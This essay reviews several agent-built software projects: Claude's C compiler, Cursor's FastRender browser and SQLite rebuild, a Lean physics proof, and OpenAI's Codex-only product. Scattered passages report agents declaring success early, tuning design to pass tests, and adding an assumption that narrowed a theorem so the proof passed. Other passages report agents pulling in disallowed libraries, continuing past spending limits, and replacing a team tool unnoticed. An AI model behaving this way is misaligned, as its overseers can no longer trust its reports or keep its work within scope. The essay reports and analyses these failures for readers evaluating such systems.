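Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework and the Swift programming language, examined the code and its history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He calls the project "real progress" and compares the compiler to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He was impressed that the agents had kept a coherent design across the whole program, which is harder than writing individual functions. But he found nothing new in that design. It followed textbooks and existing compilers,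 especially LLVM and GCC, whose code he says was in the model's training data.

This qualifies Carlini's description of the project as a "clean-room implementation", by which he means that the agents had no internet access. Lattner thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. He doesn't hold this against the agents, since he learned from GCC himself. Shape of Code searched for some of the code's comments and found no matches elsewhere, so the agents don't seem to have copied those comments word for word. Lattner also points out that nobody can write a test suite for an idea that doesn't exist yet. The project is therefore better evidence that agents can rebuild a familiar kind of program than that they can design an unfamiliar one.

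His main criticism was that several design choices seemed intended to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem. He expected the compiler to work poorly on programs unlike those in its test suite, and thought the public list of bugs supported this. According to harshanu.space, the first bug on that list was that the example program in the instructions didn't compile on fresh installations of two common Linux systems, because the compiler couldn't find some standard files.

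Shape of Code found other gaps. The compiler accepts many programs that it should reject, such as one that does arithmetic on a whole record of data instead of a number. The reviewer suggests this is because models learn mostly from code that compiles. The compiler also contains code for a standard optimisation that avoids calculating the same thing twice, but a few trials showed no sign of it in the output. An engineer who only read the code could easily assume that the optimisation worked.

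John Regehr (2026), whose group develops tools for finding compiler bugs, tested how well the compiler handled programs outside its test suite. These tools generate random C programs and check whether the compiled versions give the right results. In an earlier trial with two of the tools, the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one and 5 of 101 from the other. One bug affected negative constants in calculations with unsigned numbers, which can't be negative. In 32-bit unsigned arithmetic, C converts -8 to 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could leave it as -8.

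Regehr reduced each failing program to a few lines and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which repaired the compiler. After eleven repairs, he ran each tool overnight on around 200,000 new programs and found no more wrong translations. He had thought the design might be too specialised for its original tests ever to handle C more generally. The result suggests that Lattner was right about the gaps, but that many were easy to fix and agents could have closed them earlier with better tests. Regehr's tools cover only part of C, and he expects more bugs in the rest.

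Carlini, who used to test companies' products for security holes, worries about programmers releasing code they have never personally verified. A person working alongside an agent can catch errors as they happen, but when agents work alone, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done. He writes that the experiment excites him but also leaves him "feeling uneasy".

Lattner expects engineers at his company, Modular, to understand an agent's code as deeply as code they wrote by hand. Regehr's repairs show how easy it is to skip this step. He doesn't program in Rust, and he judged Codex's changes by whether the compiler then passed his tests. "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler," he writes, and he says he doesn't know whether the repairs were good in any other sense.

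## Cursor's web browser: how hundreds of agents were coordinated

Carlini's sixteen agents could work without an orchestrator as long as they could tell from failing tests what to do next. Cursor, which makes a programming editor with built-in agents, wanted hundreds of agents to work on one program. Its engineer Wilson Lin tried four designs that failed before he had one that could run for a week by itself. The program was FastRender, a web browser he had begun as a side project in November 2025.

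Lin explained the choice of a browser in an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. A browser is very complex, public standards describe in detail what it should do, and anyone can see on the screen how well it works. Those standards were the main specification, and the project includes copies for the agents to consult. The Rust compiler served as a verifier, because the language is strict enough that many mistakes stop a program from compiling. Early on, the agents also compared screenshots of their pages with correct ones. Lin cared more about the harness than the browser, and used the browser to measure whether the harness was improving.

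### Four designs that failed

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes first asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan of a browser engine and then repeatedly telling it to continue. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, declared success long before it had finished and got stuck on details. Lin then had it work out which parts of the browser depended on which, and manually started agents on the parts that could be built in parallel. This produced more code but not much better results, because the agents couldn't communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole.

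GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2 followed instructions more precisely, which let the harness build a simple browser that couldn't run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. A single agent would have taken far too long to build a complete one. Lin wanted to know whether spending ten times as much on computing would produce ten times as much useful work.

In his first attempt with many agents, Lin gave them equal roles and a shared file where each could see what the others were doing, claim a task and record its progress. To prevent simultaneous edits, an agent had to acquire a lock before changing the file and release it afterwards, while the others waited. Many agents kept the lock too long or never released it. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, his first account of the project, adds that some agents failed while holding the lock, tried to acquire it twice or edited the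 file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three because they spent most of their time waiting.

Lin next let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. Git protected the task files of Carlini's agents in much the same way. Lin's new scheme was more robust, but with nobody in charge, the agents chose small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard part of the browser or for making a feature work from start to finish, and they could work for a long time without making progress. Carlini's agents also picked the most obvious tasks, but every test they fixed brought the compiler closer to completion, which may be why this habit mattered less there.

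Lin then introduced separate roles. A planner decided on the approach and what to deliver. An executor was responsible for carrying out the plan and started workers for the individual tasks. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether the work was complete or needed another round. This resolved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, as in Anthropic's Research system. And because the planner made the whole plan in advance, agents that had taken a bad approach continued with it until the next round.

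The fourth design merged the planner into the executor, which now ran continuously and could add tasks without waiting for all the workers. To keep agents from drifting over several days, Lin had them rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, and summarise their context when it filled up. But the executor began to pause at random, stopped launching workers and wrote code itself. It would not plan more than a few narrow tasks, and it declared the job finished too early. Lin concluded that he had given one agent too many jobs: planning, exploring, researching, starting tasks, checking on workers, reviewing and editing code, merging the results and deciding when to stop.

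He found these faults by logging every message and command with a timestamp and having Cursor's agents search the logs for patterns. A major problem usually occurred in many agents at once, which made it easier to spot.

### Planners that write no code

The final design separates planning from coding completely. A root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for. It examines the project's current state and issues specific tasks, but isn't told which agent picks up each one. When part of the job is large enough, the planner starts a subplanner that takes full responsibility for that part, and the subplanner can start subplanners of its own, so no single planner has to understand the whole browser in detail.

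A worker takes one task and works on its own copy of the code without communicating with other agents. When it finishes, it writes a handoff covering the result and any concerns, discoveries or departures from the task. The harness passes this to the planner that requested the task. The planner receives it as a new message even if it had finished planning, so it can issue further tasks immediately instead of waiting for a batch. This solves part of the problem Cognition had with child agents that didn't share their discoveries, though workers already busy on other tasks still don't receive them.

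During the interview, Lin showed one group of agents working on CSS, the language that controls how pages look. Below the root planner, one subplanner was responsible for reading style sheets and another for matching style rules quickly to the parts of a page. One worker was reorganising the code that reads style sheets. After nearly 46 hours, the group had nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished. Its counters showed 12.9 billion sent and 514 million received, presumably tokens. The number sent would be more than six times what Carlini's agents read in two weeks.

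Each large machine ran about 300 agents. Lin split the browser into several streams of work, each with its own machine, and about 2,000 agents ran at the peak. He says there were few merge conflicts because the planners gave agents tasks that didn't overlap much. The system reached about 1,000 commits an hour (a commit is a recorded set of changes) and made 10 million tool calls in a week. The whole project has nearly 30,000 commits, according to Willison. Even if they were all made that week, the average would be about 180 an hour, so the peak can't have lasted long.

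Lin says the design provides "linear scaling of token throughput", meaning that more agents process proportionally more text. That doesn't answer his original question about useful work. He doesn't say what the browser cost, only that his experiments used "trillions of tokens", though Cursor published costs for a later version of the swarm (described below).

Lin also found that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for coding, and that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. He thinks the general models did better because the instructions also covered how to work within a harness and without a user's feedback.

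### Removing the integrator and tolerating errors

Lin originally had an integrator, an agent that checked all the workers' changes for quality and merged them. But with hundreds of workers, the integrator delayed them all. At 1,000 commits an hour, it would have had 3.6 seconds for each. Lin tried changing its prompt, then removed the integrator, since the workers could already resolve merge conflicts themselves.

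Lin also stopped requiring the code to be correct at every commit. Programmers usually try to keep a shared program working because everyone else builds on it, which is why Carlini tightened his rules. In Cursor's system, the requirement meant that one typo could halt everything. Workers left their own tasks to repair it, and many tried to fix it at once and got in each other's way. Once Lin allowed some errors, workers could carry on and rely on other agents to repair them, usually within a few commits. He reports that the error rate stayed small and constant, but gives no figures.

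Even a small, constant error rate can mean that the program almost never compiles. If the agents introduce 50 errors an hour and each lasts six minutes, an average of five errors are present at any time. If the errors arise independently, the code is free of them less than 1 percent of the time. Lin therefore suggests that an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and repair it on a separate branch before any release.

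Lin had already removed the judge when he built the continuous executor, because agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion. Some press accounts still describe judges as part of the system, including Goldman's (2026) Fortune article, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*. They match Lin's first post, from January 2026, in which a judge decides after each cycle whether to continue. Lin also says in that post that planners "should wake up when their tasks complete", and in his later post he presents this as part of the final design. The January post may therefore describe an intermediate version, and it's unclear which version wrote most of the browser.

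Without a judge, a person has to decide when to end a run. The system accepts no further instructions once it has started, so the only thing you can do is stop it, Lin told Willison.

### What outside programmers found

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, announced that the browser had more than 3 million lines of code and a rendering engine written "from scratch", and that it "kind of works". In his first post, Lin claimed over a million lines in 1,000 files. He later called the browser "almost entirely runnable" and said that Cursor never meant it for outside use. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

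Outside programmers couldn't run the browser at first. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) tried to compile the published code and got 34 errors. None of the last hundred commits compiled cleanly, and the recent changes were merged despite failing automated tests. The blogger concluded that the code had apparently never worked.

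That conclusion goes too far. At the peak rate, a hundred commits take six minutes, and a system that tolerates errors can easily go that long without a clean version. But Cursor had announced a working browser and published an arbitrary state of the code, without the repaired snapshot that Lin's method requires. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, Lin replied as wilsonzlin that the harness could leave the code incomplete for a time but did converge. He merged a newer version that compiled.

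Critics questioned whether agents alone had made that version work. On Hacker News, embedding-shapes pointed out that the names and email addresses on the commits kept changing, and suspected that people had patched the code by hand. The changing names and addresses don't prove this, since one person can commit from several machines. Lin says that nobody altered a run in progress, but he also says that agents made "the vast majority" of the commits and that he changed the instructions as the project went on. The week without intervention was therefore a single run, not the whole project.

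Willison (2026) built the repaired version and describes the result in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a comment on Lin's post of the same title. The browser opened a window and displayed web pages that were readable and mostly correct. Google's home page had unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them, and a closing quotation mark appeared several times on his own site. He was impressed, and took the obvious glitches as evidence that the agents hadn't just wrapped an existing engine.

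The "from scratch" claim drew the most criticism. A Hacker News commenter, nindalf, found that the project's list of libraries included QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, and components for reading HTML and CSS that came from Servo, an open-source browser engine also written in Rust. The project also used Taffy, a library that calculates two common kinds of page layout. Taffy's author confirmed this, but thought the code for older kinds of layout was probably the agents' own. He also judged that Servo laid out Google's home page better than Cursor's browser did.

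Lin conceded that agents could have written some of these parts, and he began to remove them. He proposed that a "from scratch" browser may use a library if other major browsers use it too. But he rejected the charge that the agents had only combined existing libraries, and listed large parts that they were developing, including the JavaScript engine, several kinds of layout and the code that draws the page. The JavaScript engine, however, was based on a parser from one of Lin's earlier projects.

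The published browser didn't run JavaScript either. Lin told Willison that the agents had switched it off while they worked on the engine. One agent had apparently added QuickJS for a similar reason, so that it could continue its own task until the others finished theirs.

Some programmers also read the code. One commenter, polyglotfacto, examined the loop that decides when the browser redraws a page. The HTML standard treats redrawing as a task like any other, after which the browser must run certain small waiting jobs. The agents' code treated it separately. The agents had the standard at hand and still misread it, so a detailed specification wasn't enough without someone who could recognise the mistake. polyglotfacto thinks experts should design the architecture and review each part at intervals, and that a judge agent can't replace them.

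Software Improvement Group, which sells software for measuring code quality, gave the browser 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability in *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026). That puts it among the worst 5 percent of systems the company sees. The company estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a system with four stars. The architecture scored 2.1 because its parts depend too heavily on each other. The scores suggest that a person who had to take over the code would struggle, but they may not predict how well agents can change it, because they come from a comparison with ordinary commercial software. The analysis didn't test whether the browser displays pages correctly.

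embedding-shapes then built a browser with a single agent. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, this took three days and 20,000 lines of Rust, compared with about 1.6 million for FastRender. It displayed HTML and CSS without any Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. A person guided this agent throughout, and FastRender was attempting much more. Still, the features that worked in FastRender were mostly the ones that a single agent could also produce. In a later exchange with Imustaskforhelp, Willison wrote that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms of agents are worthwhile.

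### What the instructions left out

Lin attributes many of the browser's faults to his own instructions. He told the agents to implement the web standards and fix bugs, but not which features mattered most. Some agents spent their time on features that web pages rarely use.

A spreadsheet program from another of Cursor's experiments seems to have the same fault. A programmer who ran it reported in the Hacker News discussion that its 700,000 or so lines of code seemed to include a full version of Excel's macro language and elaborate handling of dates and currencies. But he said the user interface offered none of this, and cells went back to old values while he typed. Another commenter counted 160,469 automatic test runs for the project, of which 247 succeeded. Most of the rest failed because the account was over its spending limit, but the agents kept working.

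Lin had also assumed that the agents would make the browser reasonably fast. They didn't balance speed against other goals until he explicitly told them to and had the harness stop anything that took too long. Some of their code used more and more memory or froze because two parts were waiting for each other. A person would have noticed, but the agents often didn't, so Lin gave them tools to limit and recover from such failures.

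The unwanted libraries came from a similar gap in the instructions. Lin had asked for a browser from scratch without specifying which parts the agents had to write themselves. The most serious omission concerned the architecture. He first asked for a simple browser without JavaScript, and the agents chose a design that couldn't be extended into a complete one.

For a later run, Lin listed the libraries that agents must not use, which fixed that problem. The agents also split the single large program into many self-contained packages. This badly broke the code, but they had most of it working again within a few days. Hundreds of agents compiling one large program had overloaded the machines' disks, and with smaller packages the system worked several times as fast. By Lin's account, agents can recover from a bad architecture if someone recognises it and starts a new run.

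Lin also changed how he wrote prompts. Prohibitions such as "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish. A checklist made agents neglect whatever wasn't on it. When he asked a planner for "many tasks", it produced only a few, but asking for 20 to 100 led it to plan on a much larger scale. These are observations from his own runs, and he published no controlled comparisons.

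## Cursor's SQLite rebuild: strong planners and cheap workers

After the browser, Lin chose a program whose behaviour is much easier to check. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) describes how Cursor's agents rebuilt SQLite, a small database engine that other programs embed to store their data. He wanted to know whether a redesigned harness would coordinate agents better than the old one, and whether a cheap model could do most of the work once an expensive one had planned it.

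### The manual and the hidden test

The agents received SQLite's 835-page manual and had to write a compatible database in Rust. Lin withheld the source code, the test suites, the finished program and internet access. To measure progress, he used sqllogictest, a suite from the SQLite project that checks whether database engines return the same results for the same queries. The project runs 7.2 million queries through it. A database's grade is the share of queries it answers correctly.

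The agents never learned that the suite existed, so they had only the manual to work from. Carlini's agents, by contrast, could see which tests failed and worked on those, which is probably why their compiler was weaker elsewhere. After each run, Cursor's staff reviewed the code for cheating and checked that the agents had built the whole database evenly.

Even a perfect grade shows only that a database gives correct results on the tests. According to SQLite's *About Sqllogictest*, the suite does not check speed, memory use, transactions or what happens when several programs use the database at once. A database could pass even if it were as slow as the one that Carlini's compiler produced, or if it lost data in a power cut. The SQLite project tests for such data loss separately, by simulating a crash in the middle of a write, damaging the data that had not yet reached the disk, and checking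 that each change either went through completely or left no trace. In total, the project has 590 times as much test code as database code.

The agents weren't given SQLite's source code, but the models had almost certainly seen it in training because it is in the public domain, just as Carlini's agents had seen LLVM and GCC. Lin's description of the job as building SQLite "from nothing but its documentation" is therefore accurate only about what the agents were given.

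### The old harness against the new one

Lin gave both harnesses the same models and the same amount of time. In two of the four combinations, one model did everything, either OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5, which belongs to Cursor's new owner, SpaceX. In the other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or its more expensive Claude Fable 5 planned the work, and Cursor's own cheap model, Composer 2.5, wrote the code.

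After four hours, the new harness had reached between 73 and 85 percent, and the old one between 11 and 77 percent. The new harness was ahead in every combination, and all four of its runs later reached 100 percent. The old harness also reached 100 percent with Fable 5 as planner, and 97 percent with Opus 4.8. It could build the database, at least with a strong planner, but it needed far more code. It used 64,305 lines with Fable 5 and 19,013 with Opus 4.8, compared with 9,908 and 4,645 under the new harness.

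These counts cover what Lin calls "engine code", a term Lin doesn't define. SQLite has about 156,000 lines of C, so 4,645 lines of Rust can hardly be the whole database. The counts probably leave out large parts of it, such as file storage, as well as the agents' own tests.

The old harness broke down with Grok 4.5. In about two hours, its agents made 68,000 commits and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, and the rate of conflicts was still rising when Lin paused the run. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, had 7,771 of these conflicts. The agents split the program into 54 packages, three of which dealt with SQL, the language of database queries. Under the new harness, Grok's agents settled on nine packages early and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, with at most 47 in any one file.

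Much of this improvement came from making fewer changes. Lin says the old run committed about 70 times as fast as the new one, which would put the new run at around 1,000 commits in two hours. If it kept that pace for four hours, it had at most one conflict for every two commits, compared with about one per commit before. Conflicts per commit may therefore have fallen only by half, while commits per hour fell by a factor of 70. The new run still got further, so most of the old run's work must have been wasted.

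Lin says the new harness peaks at around 1,000 commits per second, too many for git, so Cursor wrote its own version control system. But the Grok run's average works out to only about eight commits a minute.

Lin chose a task on which he knew the old harness had struggled, and he reports only one run for each combination, so the improvement could be smaller on other work. He also wanted to test GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, but it reacted strongly to literal or emphasised wording in the prompts and went into runaway spirals. He had no time to adapt the prompts, so he used GPT-5.5 instead. The harness works with models from several companies, but some models may need adapted prompts.

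### Settling disagreements between agents

The roles are divided as in the final browser design, with planners that write no code and workers that don't plan. Most of Lin's changes concern what happens when agents interfere with each other.

Planners without information about each other's work would duplicate it, as they did with the three SQL packages. Lin now tells planners to make design decisions themselves before they delegate, and to make sure that no two branches of the work decide the same question. This is only a prompt instruction, but the nine stable packages in the new Grok run suggest that it helped.

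Planners can also disagree even when they know about each other. SQLite, for example, puts missing values first when it sorts, while most other databases put them last. If one planner followed the SQLite manual and another followed common practice, each could keep undoing the other's changes. Software that merges files can't determine which planner is right. Lin therefore has agents record decisions in shared design documents, and any code that depends on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to the document. When two planners have recorded contradictory decisions, an agent called a reconciler merges the documents, and the change reaches the dependent code through the references.

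Ordinary merge conflicts go to a neutral agent that wrote neither change. When Lin removed the integrator from the browser project, he thought workers could resolve their own conflicts, but he now says they are bad at it and usually overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. The neutral agent has less to do than the integrator had, because it sees only the conflicting changes.

Files that many agents add to also cause conflicts, since each agent adds a little and none is responsible for the file's length. A worker can now flag a file that has grown too long. The harness then blocks further commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller files.

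Agents were also reluctant to change the core of the program, even when it needed changing. Lin thinks they learned this caution from working on existing code with people watching. The new harness lets an agent break existing code by making a core change outside its own task if it considers the change worthwhile, and the agent can leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that meets one of these errors reads the comment and adapts its own part. But if the new code behaves differently and still compiles with the old code around it, there is no error to lead other agents to the comment.

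Finally, the agents keep a folder of advice for one another, which Lin calls the Field Guide. The harness puts the folder's index into every new agent's context, and the agents decide what belongs there, within a line limit. Lin wants them to record surprises, because a model can't otherwise remember what an earlier agent learned with difficulty. He compares this to how ants and termites coordinate by leaving marks in their surroundings. He calls the early results promising but gives no measurements.

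Lin introduced these methods together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. He suspects another change, having several different reviewers examine the work, contributed a lot. He also suspects that the harness scales well mainly because it keeps each agent's context small, and less because agents work in parallel. Testing that would require a graded run by a single agent on the same task, and he didn't publish one.

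### What planning and coding cost

Lin's text gives the cheapest and the most expensive of the four graded runs. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* adds the other figures from his chart:

| Planner | Worker | Cost | Graded on the hidden suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | yes |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | yes |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | yes |
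| Opus 4.8 alone | | $5,153 | informally |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | yes |
| Fable 5 alone | | $20,057 | informally |

In the cheapest run, the workers cost $411 and planning cost $928, or 69 percent of the bill, although the planners used a small share of the tokens. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the workers cost $9,373 and planning cost $1,192, or 11 percent. Planning costs differed by $264, so the workers account for 97 percent of the difference in total cost between the two runs.

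Lin concludes that a large task needs the best models at only a few points, such as the first division of the work, the main design decisions and certain trade-offs. Once the planner has turned these into explicit instructions, a cheaper model only has to follow them.

The two runs with Opus 4.8 as planner come closest to a direct test, because only the worker model changed. Replacing Opus with Composer as the worker cut the cost by 74 percent. But Lin graded the solo Opus and Fable runs only informally, and he draws no conclusions about their quality. This also undermines The Decoder's claim that results were comparable across a 15-fold range of costs, since the most expensive run used Fable 5 alone. Among the formally graded runs, costs varied by a factor of 7.9.

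Grok 4.5, used as both planner and worker, also reached 100 percent, and its $1,928 cost was less than that of Fable 5 and Composer together. This weakens the case for an expensive planner, so the table is better evidence for using cheap workers than for using strong planners.

The cost of planning is also a poor predictor of the total cost. Fable 5 costs roughly twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so few tokens that its planning was slightly cheaper. Its workers, however, must have cost over $1,300, more than three times as much as the workers under Opus. Lin doesn't explain the difference, but Fable's shorter plans may have left the workers with more to find out for themselves.

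The three cheapest runs all use a model from Cursor or its owner. Cursor sells both Composer and the means to run fleets of agents, so it has an interest in the conclusion that most work should go to cheap workers. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, especially since Cursor also chose the task and graded the results.

### Price or quantity

The Decoder explains the gap between the workers' bills, $9,373 and $411, by saying that it "comes down almost entirely to pricing". Its own figures contradict this. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the run with Opus and Composer used 2.6 billion. Since cost is the number of tokens times their average price, the two factors can be separated. GPT-5.5's run cost about 72 cents per million tokens and the other about 51.5 cents, so

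$$\frac{10{,}565}{1{,}339} \approx \frac{14.7}{2.6} \times \frac{0.72}{0.515} \approx 5.7 \times 1.4 \approx 7.9$$

Most of the difference in total cost comes from the number of tokens. If the GPT-5.5 run had used only 2.6 billion tokens at the same average price, it would have cost about $1,870.

Price per token accounts for more of the cost difference when only the workers are compared, because the cheap run's total includes an expensive planner. The GPT-5.5 workers cost 23 times as much as the Composer workers. If workers used the same share of the tokens in both runs, the GPT-5.5 workers used 5.7 times as many tokens, at about four times the price per token.

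Four times is much less than the price lists suggest. Cursor charges $0.50 per million tokens that Composer 2.5 reads and $2.50 per million that it writes. The agency Digital Applied (2026) puts GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30, or 10 and 12 times as much. Caching probably explains the difference. An agent sends much the same text with every call, and providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. GPT-5.5's average of 72 cents is about a seventh of its list price for reading, so most of its tokens must have been cached. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives Composer's price for cached text as $0.20 instead of $0.50, which is a fairly small discount.

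That price doesn't quite fit Cursor's figures, though. Even if every token was cached, $411 would buy only 2.06 billion tokens, or 79 percent of the run's total. Either the planner used more than the "small fraction" that Lin describes, or he didn't calculate the workers' cost at list prices.

It isn't clear why GPT-5.5 used so many more tokens. It may have written wordier plans or made more mistakes as a worker, and with a single run, chance may explain part of the difference. The Fable run shows that the same worker model can use several times as many tokens under a different planner. For a job like this, the cost of the finished job is a better basis for choosing models than the price per token.

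### The comparison with a compiler

Lin compares the swarm to a compiler, which translates code through a series of intermediate forms. Planners turn a goal into a tree of tasks, then break these into smaller, more explicit tasks until a worker can write the code. If the comparison held completely, engineers could work on the specification and ignore the resulting code, much as C programmers rarely look at machine code.

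As Lin points out, the main difference is that a compiler preserves meaning at every step, whereas the swarm "is probabilistic at every one". Small errors can add up over several levels of planning, as they do over the steps in Mittal's tests. A mistake near the top is especially harmful because every task below it inherits the error. Lin says all his coordination methods exist to close this gap between the swarm and a compiler.

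A compiler also normally produces the same output from the same input. Cursor's agents, working from the same manual, wrote a 4,645-line engine in one run and a 9,908-line engine in another. Both passed the whole suite, but they may still behave differently in cases the suite doesn't test. An engineer who corrected one page of the manual and reran the swarm could therefore get a database that had also changed in ways unrelated to the correction.

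Lin expects "the right description of intent" to be the scarce resource in software engineering. The experiment doesn't show how hard it is to write one, because SQLite's developers had already done so over many years, for a program that works. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) calls this an ideal case because the manual is complete and doesn't change during the work, the Rust compiler gives constant feedback, and software can check the answers. Most product teams are still finding out what to build, and a swarm would only help them build the wrong thing faster. For such work, the article recommends a single agent or a few workers, with a person giving frequent feedback.

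The code Cursor published shows that a database built from the manual can get far and still be of limited use. It comes from the solo Opus run, which wasn't one of the graded runs. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* reports about 200,000 lines of Rust and 5,650 tests, but no command-line program and no interface for software written in C. The database also lacks the file locks that stop separate programs from writing to it at once. Lin writes that the code looks great "based on our initial glance" and invites readers to examine it.

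### A physics theorem with expensive workers

Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), three physicists in Munich, also assigned cheap and expensive models to different jobs, but divided the work differently from Cursor. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, they had agents write a formal proof of a known theorem in Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

The theorem concerns matrix-product states, which describe a chain of quantum particles by means of a set of matrices, one for each state that a particle can be in. To find the number that belongs to a particular arrangement of the chain, you multiply the matrices for its particles in order and take the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. Two different sets of matrices, *A* and *B*, can produce the same numbers. The theorem says that, once both are in a certain standard form, they do so for every length of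 chain exactly when a single invertible matrix *X* converts one set into the other:

$$B^i = X A^i X^{-1} \quad \text{for every } i$$

One direction is easy to prove because, when the matrices *B* are multiplied together, each *X*⁻¹ cancels the *X* that follows it, and the pair left at the two ends doesn't affect the trace. The other direction is hard, and the proof with its prerequisites takes up about 62,000 lines of Lean.

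An orchestrator sends out three to five workers at a time, each with its own files to edit. It chooses an expensive or cheap model for each task, though elsewhere the paper credits this choice to the human supervisor. Cheap models search Lean's library for existing results, tidy up proofs and keep the documentation up to date, while expensive models write the proofs. Before a difficult proof, a cheap model usually looks for useful results and writes a memo, and the expensive model starts only if the approach seems feasible. New agents learn from earlier ones through a limited set of shared notes, similar to Cursor's Field Guide.

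Cursor would have given proof-writing to its cheap workers. Lu and colleagues give it to strong models because a wrong attempt can damage later work, whereas a failed search is easy to repeat. Both projects may be right about their own tasks. SQLite's manual and a good plan leave a worker with few hard decisions, but a single step in a proof can take as much ingenuity as planning the whole proof.

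Between February and June 2026, the project recorded $20,206 in model costs for a library of about 227,000 lines that includes much more than this theorem. The total excludes the automated reviewers and some work on a fixed-price subscription. The orchestrator accounted for 43 percent of the cost, the proof writers for 37 percent, and the scouts for only 5 percent. An orchestrator session cost about $40 on average, against $8 for a proof writer, because it carried a much larger context. Most of the models' input was cached text, and the overall cost averaged about 70 cents per million tokens, close to the figure for Cursor's GPT-5.5 run.

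The physicists worked out their division of roles among models by trial and error during the project. They didn't repeat the project with one model in every role, so they can't say how much the division saved. Lu also developed the harness they used, so he has a stake in such systems, but he and his colleagues had no reason to favour a particular company's models.

Their project also shows that agents' work can miss the goal even when it passes a verifier as strict as Lean. In the first round, the agents added an assumption that made the theorem easier to prove but restricted it to a much smaller class of matrices. Lean accepted the proof because it was a correct proof of the narrower theorem. By the time the supervisor noticed the assumption, many later results depended on it, and removing it meant reorganising much of the earlier work. The agents also wrote roughly 2,000 lines of Lean and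 a whole chapter about chains with no particles and matrices with no rows.

The supervisor found such problems by reading a 150-page "blueprint", a version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language with links to the Lean code. Review agents helped compare it with the original papers. Each of the six rounds of review turned up 10 to 30 issues, mostly missing assumptions, mismatched definitions and overly general claims. The supervisor told the agents which statement was wrong but left the repair to them, and never wrote any Lean.

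## OpenAI's product without hand-written code

The physicists' supervisor wrote no Lean, but could compare the agents' work with published papers. A team at OpenAI similarly decided to write no code by hand for a new product, which had no theorem, manual or earlier version to follow. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the first five months. Three engineers started with an empty repository (where git keeps a project's files and their history) in late August 2025, and the team had grown to seven by February 2026. Codex wrote every line, including the tests, the documentation and the team's own tools.

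The result was about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, which are sets of changes accepted into the main copy of a program. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, at about 670 lines each, and so was responsible for more than 2,300 new lines daily. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product, though Lopopolo doesn't say what it does. He estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long, but nobody built a hand-written version for comparison. The number of lines is weak evidence of progress, since Cursor's old harness once needed more than six times as many lines as its new one to build the same database.

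Lopopolo explained the rule in a Latent Space interview, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*. His group develops agents for OpenAI to sell to companies, and he thought the agents should be able to do everything he did. If he refused to write code, he could only do his job by getting an agent to do it. According to Latent Space, the team uses a billion tokens a day, which would cost an outside customer roughly $2,000 to $3,000.

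### What the engineers did all day

For the first month and a half, the work was ten times slower than if Lopopolo had written the code himself, because the agents lacked the tools and building blocks they needed. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what was missing from its environment and had Codex add it, rather than telling the agent to try harder or fixing the code themselves.

At first, Codex had no good way to check whether a change worked in the running application. The team let each agent start its own copy of the application, click through it, take screenshots, and read its logs and timings. An engineer could then ask for the application to start in under 800 milliseconds, and the agent could measure whether it did.

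The engineers spent the rest of their time deciding what to build, turning users' feedback into acceptance criteria (the conditions a finished change must meet) and describing tasks. An agent then made the change, tested it, answered comments from other agents that reviewed it, and often merged it. A single run could last more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. The engineers could review pull requests but didn't have to, and by the time of the interview they did most of their reviewing after the merge. A person still had to approve a basic test of the application before each release.

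This left the engineers without a full understanding of their own product. Someone on the team had an agent replace the tool Codex used to operate the application, and Lopopolo had "zero idea that this had occurred". The team met for 45 minutes every day, largely to keep everyone up to date on the code.

### Keeping the specification next to the code

The team first put all its instructions in one large file called AGENTS.md, which the harness adds to every agent's context. The file took up space the agents needed for the task and the code, and agents couldn't tell which of its many rules mattered or were still valid. People stopped updating the file, and they couldn't easily check it with software.

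The team cut the file to about 100 lines that mainly list where to find things. They moved the details to a folder of documents covering the product's intended behaviour, the design and its reasons, and known weaknesses. A small change gets a short, disposable plan. For a complex one, the agent keeps a written plan with a log of progress and decisions, so that a later agent can find out why the code looks as it does. All of this is in the same repository as the code, so git records every version. Automated tests check that the documents link to each other and are up to date. An agent also looks regularly for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

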